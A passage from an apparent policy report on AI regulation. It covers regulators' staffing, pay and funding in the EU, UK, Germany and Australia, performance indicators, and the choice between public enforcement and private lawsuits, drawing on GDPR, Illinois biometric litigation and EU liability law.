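More staff are planned, but reports conflict on when they will arrive. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), reported on 31 July that the office was expanding by 38 people. The official cited by Soares said the same 38 posts were a proposal that depends on the EU's 2027 budget, and Politis expected about 40 posts to open during 2027. The 2027 date seems more likely. Until then, the 70 current staff have to supervise model developers, write guidance, and handle the AI systems that the omnibus transferred to them.

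Whether 70 staff are enough depends on what they try to do. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued since the office's first year, when he counted about 30 people implementing the Act, that it needs more than 200 for that work. Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI told Soares that the office should instead concentrate its limited staff on the few developers of the most capable models. This makes sense for catastrophic risks, but the office sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies, and a small developer that expects no follow-up has little reason to answer carefully.

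National authorities are further behind. Article 70 of the AI Act requires each state to give its authorities adequate money, staff and technical resources, but doesn't define "adequate". The Future of Life Institute found that by 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 states had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires, and six had designated neither. Germany was among the late states, and its bill to implement the Act became law in July, according to the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

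Germany's plan also shows that looking at only one agency can be misleading. The government estimated the total cost to public bodies at €49 million a year, two thirds of which falls on the federal states. Their existing inspectors will also have to check the AI in products such as machinery.

Australia's institute has much less funding. A table published by the Parliament of Australia lists A$29.8 million to set it up. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reported A$29.9 million over four years, with A$3.5 million for the financial year then under way. That averages about A$7.5 million a year, a sixteenth of the A$120 million she reported for its British counterpart. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, called the investment substantial and said the institute's capability would grow.

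That budget came before the plan for a frontier regulator that would rely on the institute for technical help. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, called for up to A$100 million a year. The article presented the spending partly as a way to build an industry, which is a weak basis for a regulator's budget, but the amount is close to what Britain already spends.

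### A staffing estimate

A legislature can roughly estimate how many inspectors a guardrail law needs. Assuming there are 2,000 registered high-risk systems, the regulator inspects 5% of them a year, each inspection takes 30 person-days and each inspector works 200 days a year, the regulator would need 15 inspectors.

2,000 × 0.05 × 30 ÷ 200 = 15 inspectors

| Share inspected each year | Days per inspection | Inspections | Inspectors |
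|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 100 | 15 |
| 10% | 30 | 200 | 30 |
| 5% | 60 | 100 | 30 |
| 10% | 60 | 200 | 60 |

If the regulator inspected 5% of systems a year, each would be inspected once in 20 years on average, which is longer than most AI products last. Doubling either the share of systems inspected or the depth of each inspection doubles the staff needed, so the regulator has to choose between inspecting more systems and understanding each one better. Thirty days might be enough for a scoring tool, but it would not be enough for a frontier developer. METR's study of Anthropic took nearly 140 person-days and mainly answered one question.

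The estimate leaves out complaints and litigation. If 1,000 complaints arrive each year and each takes two days, the regulator needs ten more people. If it moves ten inspectors onto complaints instead, five remain, and inspections fall from 100 to 33. One court case that takes 500 person-days would occupy another two and a half people for a year.

Germany's bill allows a rough check on these numbers, because the government listed the minutes it expects each task to take. If each post covers 200 eight-hour days a year, the Federal Network Agency needs about 17.8 posts for market surveillance, 5.8 for complaints and 1.7 for fines. The rest of its 43 posts are for work such as advice, coordination and the sandbox. Market surveillance takes about two fifths of the total, so a regulator with 15 inspectors and the same mix of work would need about 36 people in all.

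The estimate of 1.7 posts for fines looks particularly low. That is about 330 working days a year, which might cover several simple cases but not a long dispute with a large developer. The government admitted that its estimates were uncertain because its agencies had no comparable work to base them on, and it plans to review them.

Software could reduce the regulator's workload. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, argued that the authorities could manage with the planned staff only if they used AI extensively themselves. An AI model can compare 200 test reports overnight and flag those with no results for small firms. An inspector should still check the model's findings, especially if the company that built it is under investigation.

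### Pay and recruitment

The EU AI Office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Low taxes on EU staff narrow the gap only slightly.

Slow hiring made this worse. Applicants took other jobs while they waited months for an answer, and the office could employ only EU citizens. About nine months after applications closed, it was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office had more than 125 staff in 2025 and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of that year, but by July 2026 it had grown by only about 20.

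Britain has recruited more successfully by relaxing its own rules. The AI Security Institute pays technical staff more than the usual civil service rates, accepts applicants of almost any nationality for many of those jobs and hires quickly. Its leaders have included former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025, so public bodies also lose specialists to each other. The institute's work differs somewhat from the AI Office's, however, and some researchers may prefer studying new models to writing decisions that a court will scrutinise.

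No regulator can match a million-dollar salary, but a government could pay a few key staff more. An extra €150,000 each for ten key evaluators would cost €1.5 million a year, about a tenth of the German agency's AI budget. Early access to frontier models and permission to publish research would also attract people who care about more than pay.

### Movement between regulator and industry

Under a secondment, a company or charity lends an employee to the regulator for a fixed period. The Future of Life Institute (2024) recommended secondments, along with competitive salaries, to bring expertise into the AI Office on a limited budget. However, an engineer who will return to a developer next year may avoid offending it, or may tell it what they learned about its competitors. Secondments are safer when the staff come from universities or charities, or when they write technical guidance rather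 than investigate companies.

Permanent staff also leave for industry, and research on the effects is mixed. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found that lawyers at the US financial markets regulator who later joined firms defending its targets had generally been tougher in their cases, apparently because winning showed their skill. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners were more lenient towards firms that later hired them, granting those firms more patents.

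An AI evaluator's job is closer to a patent examiner's than to that of a lawyer who takes developers to court. The evaluator decides whether a model passes, often using judgement that outsiders cannot check, and is likely to work next for the model's developer. The lawyer at least has to persuade a judge in public.

Regulators usually limit conflicts of interest by keeping new staff off cases about their former employer, making them sell any shares in it, and barring departing staff from joining a company they recently investigated. A ban of a year or two makes the job less attractive, but the regulator can offset this by paying part of the person's salary during the ban. It can also have two evaluators sign each important finding, so that one person's career plans have less influence on it.

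### Who pays

#### General taxation

The AI Office and Germany's Federal Network Agency depend on public budgets for their AI work. The companies they supervise can't threaten to withhold this money, but ministers and legislators can. Funding for the office's 38 extra posts has to compete with farm subsidies and defence in the EU budget, while the US government is pressing Europe to relax its digital rules. A government that dislikes a regulator's decisions can cut its funding without changing the law. A budget fixed for three to five years offers some protection against this.

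#### Fees and levies

Financial regulators commonly charge the firms they supervise. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gets its income from these fees rather than general taxation, and Germany's BaFin also relies on levies. Australia charges financial firms for the work of its regulator, ASIC, but sends the money through the government's budget, so ministers still control how much ASIC can spend.

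The EU also charges the largest online platforms and search engines for their supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission estimates the cost and divides it among the companies largely by number of users, up to 0.05% of each company's worldwide annual net income. Meta and TikTok challenged the method, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions on their 2023 fees. The court objected to the type of legal act the Commission had used but did not object to charging a fee, and it gave the Commission up to a year to correct the mistake.

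Legislators should not copy that cap for AI, because a company with no profit would pay nothing. Frontier developers can spend billions on new models while reporting losses, so they would escape the fee in the years when they most need supervision. A levy based on revenue or computing expenses would avoid this.

Charging a flat fee for each registered system would be a mistake too. At German costs, a 36-person regulator would need about €11 million a year, or roughly €5,700 from each of 2,000 systems. That would matter little to a bank's supplier but might matter to a start-up. The fee would also give every developer a new reason to claim that its system is exempt from registration.

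Levies make a regulator less dependent on ministers but can make it more dependent on industry. A regulator that gets half its budget from one developer would lose that money if the developer left the country. Companies that pay also tend to demand a say in how the regulator spends the money. Legislators can limit both problems by putting the levy formula in law and having the treasury cover any shortfall.

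#### Retained fines

A regulator could also keep the fines it imposes, which seems fair because companies that break the law would pay for enforcing it. However, the income is unpredictable, and a regulator that was good at preventing violations would run out of money. Keeping fines also gives officials a reason to pursue rich companies rather than dangerous ones, and to impose a fine when an order to repair the system would do more good.

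Police forces in the United States have a similar incentive because many can keep property they seize in drug cases. In *Finders Keepers* (2007), Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson found that police responded to this incentive, but that local governments took back much of the gain by cutting police budgets. Letting a regulator keep its fines may therefore not increase its total budget.

Britain has a reasonable compromise. The Financial Conduct Authority keeps enough of its penalties to cover enforcement costs and passes the rest to the Treasury. The Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, can keep up to £7.5 million of its penalties a year for legal costs. An AI regulator could combine a similar rule with a levy on revenue, so that one expensive case against a frontier developer does not use up the money for inspections.

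### What happened in data protection

Europe's data protection authorities have been able to investigate broadly and impose large fines since 2018, so they are the best available guide to what a thinly staffed digital regulator can do.

In the European Data Protection Board's 2022 survey, a large majority of data protection authorities said they had too few staff. For *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 representatives of these authorities from all 27 member states. Many described a shortage of money and technical experts. Some authorities spent so much time on complaints that they could do few investigations of their own. The Dutch authority had almost 10,000 complaints waiting at the end of 2020.

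The campaign group noyb calculated in 2025 that only 1.3% of cases before the authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. It sees this as evidence that companies can ignore the law with little risk. Noyb files many of the complaints itself, so it is not a neutral observer, but it based the figure on the authorities' own statistics.

The authorities give a different account. Together they receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, according to the Commission's 2024 review of the law. Several said that many complaints were trivial but that they had to deal with each one. By the time of the review, the authorities had resolved thousands of complaints through settlements between the parties, which often give complainants what they want faster than a fine would. They had also opened more than 20,000 investigations on their own initiative and imposed fines of about €4.2 billion.

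A low share of fines therefore proves little, because nobody knows how many of the complaints deserved one. Staff accounts of abandoned investigations and the years it took to resolve cases against the largest companies are stronger evidence of a problem. More money alone would not have solved it. Ireland more than doubled its authority's budget between 2018 and 2023, but other countries' authorities still overruled central parts of its decisions on Meta.

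AI regulators have an advantage over the privacy authorities because the AI Act does not entitle a complainant to a decision. An authority can therefore use a hundred similar complaints as evidence for one investigation. It should also keep some inspectors off complaints permanently, so that inspections continue in years with many complaints.

### Activity and outcomes

Regulators usually report what they did, since this is easy to count. DSIT, the British ministry that runs the AI Security Institute, reported that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. Germany's Federal Network Agency recorded over 50,000 visits to its AI advice pages in about six months, but only about 90 enquiries, according to the German government's *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik* (2026). These numbers don't show whether any AI system became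 safer.

Counts of cases and fines are hard to interpret because they can rise for opposite reasons. Fines could double because the regulator is finding more breaches, because companies are committing more, or because officials have switched to easy cases. The German office that supervises online platforms received 884 complaints in 2024 and had imposed no penalties by February 2026. The office may have had few serious cases it could take, because the Commission and other countries' authorities supervise most of the largest platforms, so the lack of penalties doesn't necessarily mean it was inactive.

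Targets make these counts even less useful for judging the regulator. If a legislature rewards the number of completed cases, the regulator gains more by fining 50 shops for unlabelled chatbots than by spending the same time investigating one scoring tool.

Outcomes are what the guardrails are supposed to change, such as how many systems have had a proper test and how often they make harmful mistakes. The regulator can measure the first of these by checking systems at random each year. Suppose that 40 of 100 randomly chosen systems lack an adequate test in the first year, and 20 of another 100 do two years later. The fall is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of

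1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) ≈ 0.124

or about 12 points, so compliance has almost certainly improved. With only 20 systems in each sample, the margin would be 28 points and the same fall could be chance.

The regulator in the staffing estimate carries out 100 full inspections a year and needs most of them for suspicious cases. But it can find out whether a test exists without a full inspection. If an official spends two days obtaining and reading each test report, 100 random checks take 200 days, which one person could do in a year. These checks are probably the cheapest useful measure of performance an AI regulator has.

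Better compliance does not prove that the regulator caused it, because error rates may fall when developers have better models. A randomised comparison, like the California study of workplace inspections, could separate the regulator's effect from the effect of better models.

### What a legislature should ask for

No single indicator is safe from manipulation, so a legislature should require several.

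| Indicator | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of randomly checked systems with adequate tests | How common compliance is | Officials may accept weak tests |
| Error rates before and after an order | Whether the order helped the people affected | Officials may pick faults that are easy to repair |
| Time from first evidence to correction | Whether the regulator acts while it still matters | Hard cases may disappear through early closure |
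| Age of open complaints | Which problems the regulator neglects | Rejecting complaints quickly also clears the backlog |
| Serious cases closed without action, with reasons | Possible capture or lack of staff | The reasons may be vague |
| Share of decisions that courts overturn | Quality of the legal work | A timid regulator rarely loses |
| Vacancies and departures by profession, including moves to supervised companies | Whether it can do the work at all | Generalists may fill specialist posts |

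The report should also cover the costs to companies, since a regulator could raise compliance by demanding useless paperwork, but these costs should not dominate it. Germany plans to evaluate its supervision under two related EU data laws by asking whether it was friendly to innovation and light on bureaucracy, and a regulator that did nothing would score well on both criteria.

Someone other than the regulator should check a sample of the results, as New York State's comptroller did with the city's checks on hiring tools. Legislators also need to be able to question the regulator's leaders. In September 2026, the UK's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the AI Security Institute that it had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when members would be away. A statute could prevent this by requiring the head of the regulator to appear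 before a committee at least twice a year and to answer written questions within a set time.

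## Deciding whether individuals may sue

Even a well-run regulator will not act on most breaches. The regulator in the staffing estimate would inspect each system about once in 20 years, and a fine over the credit-scoring tool would usually go to the state rather than to the small business that lost its loan. A legislature can add enforcers by creating a private right of action, which lets people sue over a breach themselves, but it has to weigh the extra enforcement against the extra lawsuits.

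### Liability and regulation compared

The standard comparison is the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in a law journal in 1984). He considered when society should make firms pay for harm afterwards and when it should impose safety rules beforehand. He named four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

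Liability works better than regulation when firms understand a danger better than officials do, because a firm that expects to pay for harm will use its own knowledge to prevent it. The best argument for liability is that AI developers usually know far more about their models than a regulator does. That argument is weaker for faults that no one at the company considered, such as the scoring tool's errors on small firms.

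The threat of damages works only on firms that can pay them, whereas a regulator can order a test whatever the company is worth. If the tool wrongly refused 2,000 businesses a year and each lost A$20,000, the total would be A$40 million, which could bankrupt a software company with A$20 million in annual sales. The banks could pay, as could a frontier developer in most cases, but the damages from a catastrophe might exceed even a frontier developer's assets.

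Many AI developers would also avoid being sued, because people seldom know that a faulty system harmed them. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, corrects for this as Becker did for fines, by dividing the harm by the probability that the firm has to pay for it. If only one in 100 wrongly refused businesses sued successfully, a court would have to award that business A$2 million for a loss of A$20,000, which few legislatures would accept.

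It is less clear whether regulation or lawsuits cost less to administer. Regulators have to check companies that never hurt anyone, while courts do nothing until someone sues. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, treats this as a basic advantage of negligence law, under which a firm pays only if it took too little care. But lawsuits are expensive once they start. Shavell cites estimates that legal costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

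For high-risk AI, the risk of bankruptcy and the difficulty of detecting harm favour regulation, while developers' superior knowledge favours liability. A legislature can use both, and Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that this is generally better than using either alone, since regulators lack knowledge and some firms escape liability. His conclusion is theoretical, and negligence law also needs courts that can judge how much care was enough, which is difficult while auditors still disagree about how to test an AI system.

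### A new right to sue over a breach

The strongest option is the new cause of action that Farthing and colleagues hesitated over, because it would let people sue over a breach even if it caused them no loss. For instance, the large company that got its loan could sue over the missing test.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in a 2021 credit reporting case. The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly marked thousands of people's files as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court held that only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members could seek damages in federal court, because theirs were the only misleading reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice similarly ruled that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation, though the harm does not have to be serious.

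Requiring people to prove harm largely addresses the worry about empty claims and is easy to write into a statute, but nobody could sue until the harm had happened. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting anyone the system is likely to affect ask a court to order the test, without claiming money.

Some harms are real but hard to value, such as an employer's failure to tell a rejected applicant that AI was involved in the decision. Letting claimants recover a fixed sum avoids a long argument over the amount. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires a claimant to have suffered an injury, and allows them to recover their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

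Small fixed sums add up in a class action, where one case covers everyone in the same position. At A$1,000 each, 24,000 loan applicants would be owed A$24 million. A cap on the total prevents this. US law on loan disclosures, for example, limits the fixed damages in a class action to $1 million or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less, but does not cap damages for actual losses.

### Victoria's piggy-back provision

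Farthing and colleagues preferred a piggy-back provision, which helps only people who already have a claim. They modelled it on section 39(1) of the Charter of Human Rights and Responsibilities, which the Australian state of Victoria passed in 2006. The Charter binds public authorities, including ministers and the police. If a person can already ask a court for a remedy because an authority's act was unlawful on some other ground, section 39(1) lets them seek the same remedy on the ground that the act breached the Charter. According to Farthing and colleagues, the drafters chose this wording because the state government had said it would not create a new right to sue.

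The existing claim is often for judicial review, in which a court checks whether an official decision was lawful. In 2015 Victoria's Court of Appeal set aside a refusal to investigate a young man's complaint of police violence, because the decision-maker had not properly considered his human rights. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully by holding children in a unit of an adult prison. The provision can therefore be powerful for someone with the right kind of case.

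Victoria's human rights Charter gives people a remedy for a breach only if they also have another legal claim. Critics call this rule obscure because the text does not make clear whether the other claim has to succeed or merely has to be available, and litigants spent years arguing over the point. Queensland avoided the problem in its Human Rights Act of 2019, which allows the remedy even if the other claim fails. A deeper criticism is that people without another claim get nothing, however serious the breach. Michael Brett Young, who reviewed the Charter for the Victorian government in 2015, recommended letting people bring a case directly.

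A guardrail law could not simply copy section 39, because the section also bars damages for a breach of the Charter. An exact copy would be nearly useless to a business that wants to recover its losses. The drafters would also have to decide what legal effect a breach would have. In Victoria, a breach of the Charter is itself a ground for the remedy, whereas in Farthing and colleagues' bank example, the missing test is only evidence that the bank did not act as a prudent banker would. A court could accept that evidence and still decide that a prudent banker would have trusted the supplier.

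### Leaving enforcement to a public authority

Under the third design, only a public authority can enforce the guardrails. It can choose cases for their importance, interpret the guardrails consistently and give companies time to correct honest mistakes, but nobody else can act on violations it does not pursue.

US states have mostly chosen this design for their AI laws. The main exceptions are narrow, such as California's chatbot law.

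| Law | Start | Who enforces it | Can individuals sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, AI law (House Bill 149) | January 2026 | Attorney general; licensing agencies can add sanctions | No |
| California, frontier AI law | January 2026 | Attorney general | Only employees, over retaliation for whistleblowing |
| California, automated-decision rules | January 2027 | Privacy agency and attorney general | No |
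| Colorado, automated-decision law | January 2027 | Attorney general | No, but existing claims survive |
| New York, RAISE Act on frontier AI | January 2027 | Attorney general | No |

Colorado reached this position after a long fight over what the duties should be. Its 2024 act required risk management, yearly impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI, and also left enforcement to the attorney general. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) recounts the delays that followed and the lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI. The state replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect.

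Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, mainly requires notices, records and an opportunity for human review. A developer has to tell deployers about a system's "known limitations", but a developer that never tested its system on some group has no known limitation to report for that group. Before suing, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a breach that seems fixable, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This 60-day requirement expires in 2030.

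Breaking Colorado's AI law counts as a deceptive trade practice, for which consumers can normally sue. The legislature prevented them from doing so by giving the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce the law. For the first year, it gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, although the department can also assign existing staff. The work covers decisions about jobs, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care and public benefits across the state.

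The department has told businesses that it will at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement does not bind the attorney general, so companies cannot rely on it when planning. For applicants, the problem is that the attorney general probably won't pursue an employer that carelessly omits a notice, and the applicant may not sue.

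Colorado and Texas treat claims under other laws differently. Colorado expressly preserves claims under existing law, such as discrimination law, but does not say whether a claimant may use a breach of the AI law as evidence. The Texas AI law, as worded in Counsel Stack's *Texas Statutes* (2026), "does not provide a basis for" a private claim under that law "or any other law". This would probably also prevent a claimant from using a breach of the AI law to support a claim under another law. A legislature that wants only public authorities to enforce its AI law should decide which approach it intends.

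### The small business's claim under each design

Assume that the guardrail law protects small companies, and that the business lost A$200,000 in profit because the bank refused it credit.

| | New cause of action | Piggy-back provision | No private right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the business can sue | The bank and the software company | The bank, and the software company only if it has some other claim against it | The same as under a piggy-back provision |
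| What it must prove | A broken guardrail, its loss, and that the breach caused the loss | Its existing claim, with the broken guardrail as support, and the loss that followed | Its existing claim, with no help from the guardrail |
| What it can recover | Its loss, up to any cap | Whatever the existing claim allows | The same, plus anything the regulator gets the companies to pay |

The software company is the hardest party to sue. The business has no contract with it, and Australian courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss caused by a stranger's carelessness. Of the three designs, only a new cause of action would reliably allow a claim against the company that skipped the test.

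Under every design, the business has to show that the fault cost it the loan. In the regulator's larger sample, the tool refused 15% of creditworthy small firms and 5% of large ones. If a properly tested tool would have refused only 5% of small firms as well, the share of wrongly refused small firms that the missing test had harmed is

(0.15 − 0.05) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 67%

Civil courts generally require a claimant to show that its case is more likely true than not. A business that can prove it was creditworthy should therefore succeed on causation, provided that the court accepts statistical evidence. If the tool had refused 9% of small firms, the missing test would have harmed only 44% of those refused. Every refused firm could then lose in court, including those that were harmed.

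Australian courts can instead treat some losses as a lost commercial opportunity and value them by probability. On these figures, the business would get about two thirds of A$200,000, or A$133,000. Obtaining 600 loan files and hiring a statistician could use up much of that. A business that lost A$20,000 would have no financial reason to sue.

### Presuming that the deployer is liable

A claimant may not know whether the fault lies with the bank, its software supplier or a third company whose model the tool runs on. Farthing and colleagues propose presuming that the deployer is liable unless it proves that another company was responsible, in which case that company would be liable instead. They took this idea, which lawyers call a rebuttable presumption, from a 2021 report by the Australian Human Rights Commission.

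This presumption would spare the small business from investigating the supply chain. It would also give the bank a reason to ask for test results on small firms before buying the tool. But the business would still have to prove that the refusal was unjustified and caused its loss, so the presumption would do more to determine which company pays than whether the business is compensated. The statute should also make the software company liable to the business once the bank has shifted responsibility to it. Otherwise, the bank could win its case and leave the business with nobody to sue.

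Contracts can undermine the arrangement. A large developer might make a small deployer promise to cover any damages, a practice the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected to. The Colorado General Assembly made many such clauses void in discrimination cases over AI decisions, and told courts to divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each did. But dividing fault creates a different risk for the claimant, who may collect only 30% of the damages if a court assigns the other 70% to a software company that has gone bankrupt.

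California has taken a smaller step. Since January 2026, a company sued over harm from an AI system it developed, modified or used cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### Fifteen hundred lawsuits in Illinois

The best evidence on letting individuals sue over procedural duties comes from Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act. The act requires a company to give notice and get written consent before it collects fingerprints, face scans or similar data, and to publish a policy on deleting them. No state agency enforces it, according to NBC Chicago's *Here's a Look at Settlements Stemming From Illinois' Biometric Privacy Act*. Individuals can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one, and they have filed more than 1,500 lawsuits since 2018, according to the National Law Review.

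Two decisions of the Illinois Supreme Court made the act unusually severe. In 2019 the court ruled that claimants did not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. In 2023, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, it ruled that each scan was a separate violation. A worker who scans a finger four times a day for 250 days a year makes 1,000 scans, which at $1,000 each comes to $1 million. White Castle estimated that it could owe its workers more than $17 billion.

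The threat of such sums encouraged companies to settle. The law firm Taft (2024) complained of "ruinous results for businesses" and cited the only case that had gone to trial, in which a jury's verdict led to damages of $228 million against the railway company BNSF. The judge later threw out that amount, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

In August 2024 the Illinois legislature kept the private right of action but limited each person to "at most, one recovery" for repeated scans by the same method, as quoted in Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit*. The worker's claim fell from $1 million to $1,000. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Limiting Damages Applies Retroactively* (2024) reports that a federal appeals court has since applied the limit to cases already under way.

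Texas has a similar biometric law that only its attorney general can enforce. Facebook or its parent company was sued in each state over the feature that recognised faces in photos, so the comparison is unusually direct.

| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Law passed | 2008 | 2009 |
| Who sued Facebook or its parent, Meta | Users | Attorney general |
| First suit | 2015 | 2022 |
| Settlement | $650 million, in 2020 | $1.4 billion, in 2024 |
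| Who received the money | Users who filed a claim, and their lawyers | The state |

The users sued seven years before the attorney general did. Facebook shut the feature down in 2021, after the Illinois settlement and before the Texas suit. The company cited wider public concern and unclear rules, so the settlement was probably only part of the reason. Texas obtained more than twice as much money, but the people whose faces Facebook had scanned received none of it.

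Individual payouts vary widely. Fortune (2020) reported that a judge rejected Facebook's first offer as too low, which added $100 million to the settlement. Users eventually got $397 each. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported an expected claims rate of 22% in that case and only 1% to 2% of national users in a $92 million settlement with TikTok. In a later case over Instagram, Proskauer put the number of eligible people at about 4 million. If all of them had claimed, the $68.5 million settlement would have given them $17 each before lawyers' fees.

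A guardrail law would probably produce fewer lawsuits than this. A worker who scans a finger every morning knows that it happened and whether the employer asked for consent, but a borrower cannot tell that a lender failed to test its AI system. Private claims would therefore be most useful for the guardrails on telling people about AI and letting them challenge decisions, because the people affected can notice a breach.

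### What the EU adopted and what it withdrew

The AI Act gives individuals no right to compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue under national negligence law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI. They could also have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's output. Farthing and colleagues list three conditions for that presumption:

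1. the claimant had proved that the company was at fault;
2. the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output;
3. the output had led to the damage.

The small business could have used this to argue that the missing test led to the bad score, and the software company would have had to disprove it. But the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims over a refused loan or job still depend on each country's rules of proof.

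The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. If a company substantially changes an older AI system through an update, the new rules can apply from the date of the change.

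Suppose that a hospital's triage tool underrates a patient's symptoms and the delay injures the patient. The patient can sue the tool's developer as follows:

1. The patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
2. If the developer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the tool was defective. It presumes the same if the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.
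3. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because the technology is complex, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.
4. The developer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

This is close to a piggy-back provision, because a breach of a safety duty helps to prove an existing type of claim. It is much more useful than Victoria's version, since the claimant can get damages and evidence. But it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. Only individuals can claim. A company that a bank wrongly turns down cannot use it, and neither can a person who loses a job offer, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination.

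The EU has put the AI Act on the list of laws under which approved consumer organisations can bring cases on behalf of consumers. Such an organisation could therefore ask a court to stop a breach even if the regulator had not acted.

### The case for and against private claims

The best argument for letting people sue is that public enforcement depends on a few officials with a limited budget that politicians can cut. Colorado has 0.4 of an extra employee for its whole law. Private claimants do not need an appropriation or a minister's approval, and the Facebook case shows that they can act years before a public authority does. They can also recover their own losses, which a fine does not repay.

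Opponents reply that claimants and their lawyers choose cases for the money, which has little to do with the danger a lawsuit would prevent. Shavell makes the general point that people may sue when the defendant could not have reduced the risk, and may not sue over an easily prevented harm if each loss is smaller than the legal costs. In Illinois, a large share of the cases concerned employers that used finger or hand scans to record working hours, where a missing consent form was easy to prove. Some companies responded by avoiding the state. Sony, for instance, does not sell its robot dog Aibo there because it recognises faces.

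Lawsuits are also an inefficient way to compensate people. The US Federal Trade Commission studied class actions that required consumers to file a claim, and found in 2019 that about 4% of those notified did so, or 9% in the median case. Facebook's users did better. Their lawyers received $97.5 million, or about 18 cents for every dollar left for users, excluding the courts' costs and Facebook's own. Shavell argues that if compensation were the only aim, insurance would provide it more cheaply, so liability has to be justified largely by deterrence.

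Most of the trouble in Illinois came from awarding fixed damages, multiplied by the number of scans, to people with no proven loss. A guardrail law need not copy either feature. It could let people sue only for losses they can prove, and let them sue developers as well as deployers. This would go further than the piggy-back provision that Farthing and colleagues recommended, because the small business could sue the software company. It would also produce few cases, because most people harmed by an untested system would still not know it was untested.

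## Coordinating the regulator with private claims

If a legislature empowers a regulator to enforce the guardrails and also lets harmed people sue, a company that skips a required test can face two cases. The law then has to settle which case goes first, what each can use from the other and how much the company pays in total. Courts and regulators have almost no experience with this in AI law, but they have plenty in competition and data protection law.

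### Whether to complain to the regulator first

A law can require every claimant to go to the regulator first. In the United States, a worker who alleges discrimination must normally file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and can ask for permission to sue if the agency has not finished after 180 days. The agency hears about each dispute and resolves some of them cheaply. But every claimant has to wait, and a worker who misses the agency's deadline usually loses the right to sue as well.

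The GDPR lets people complain to a regulator and sue in court at the same time. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Nemzeti Adatvedelmi es Informacioszabadsag Hatosag* (C-132/21, 2023). A shareholder in a Hungarian company wanted a recording of the answers to questions he had asked at its general meeting. The company sent only the parts in which he spoke. The data protection authority rejected his complaint, but a civil court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR. Another court, reviewing the authority's decision, asked the Court of Justice whose view had priority. The Court of Justice replied that neither did, and that people may use the two routes "concurrently with and independently of each other". It left member states to work out how to avoid contradictory decisions.

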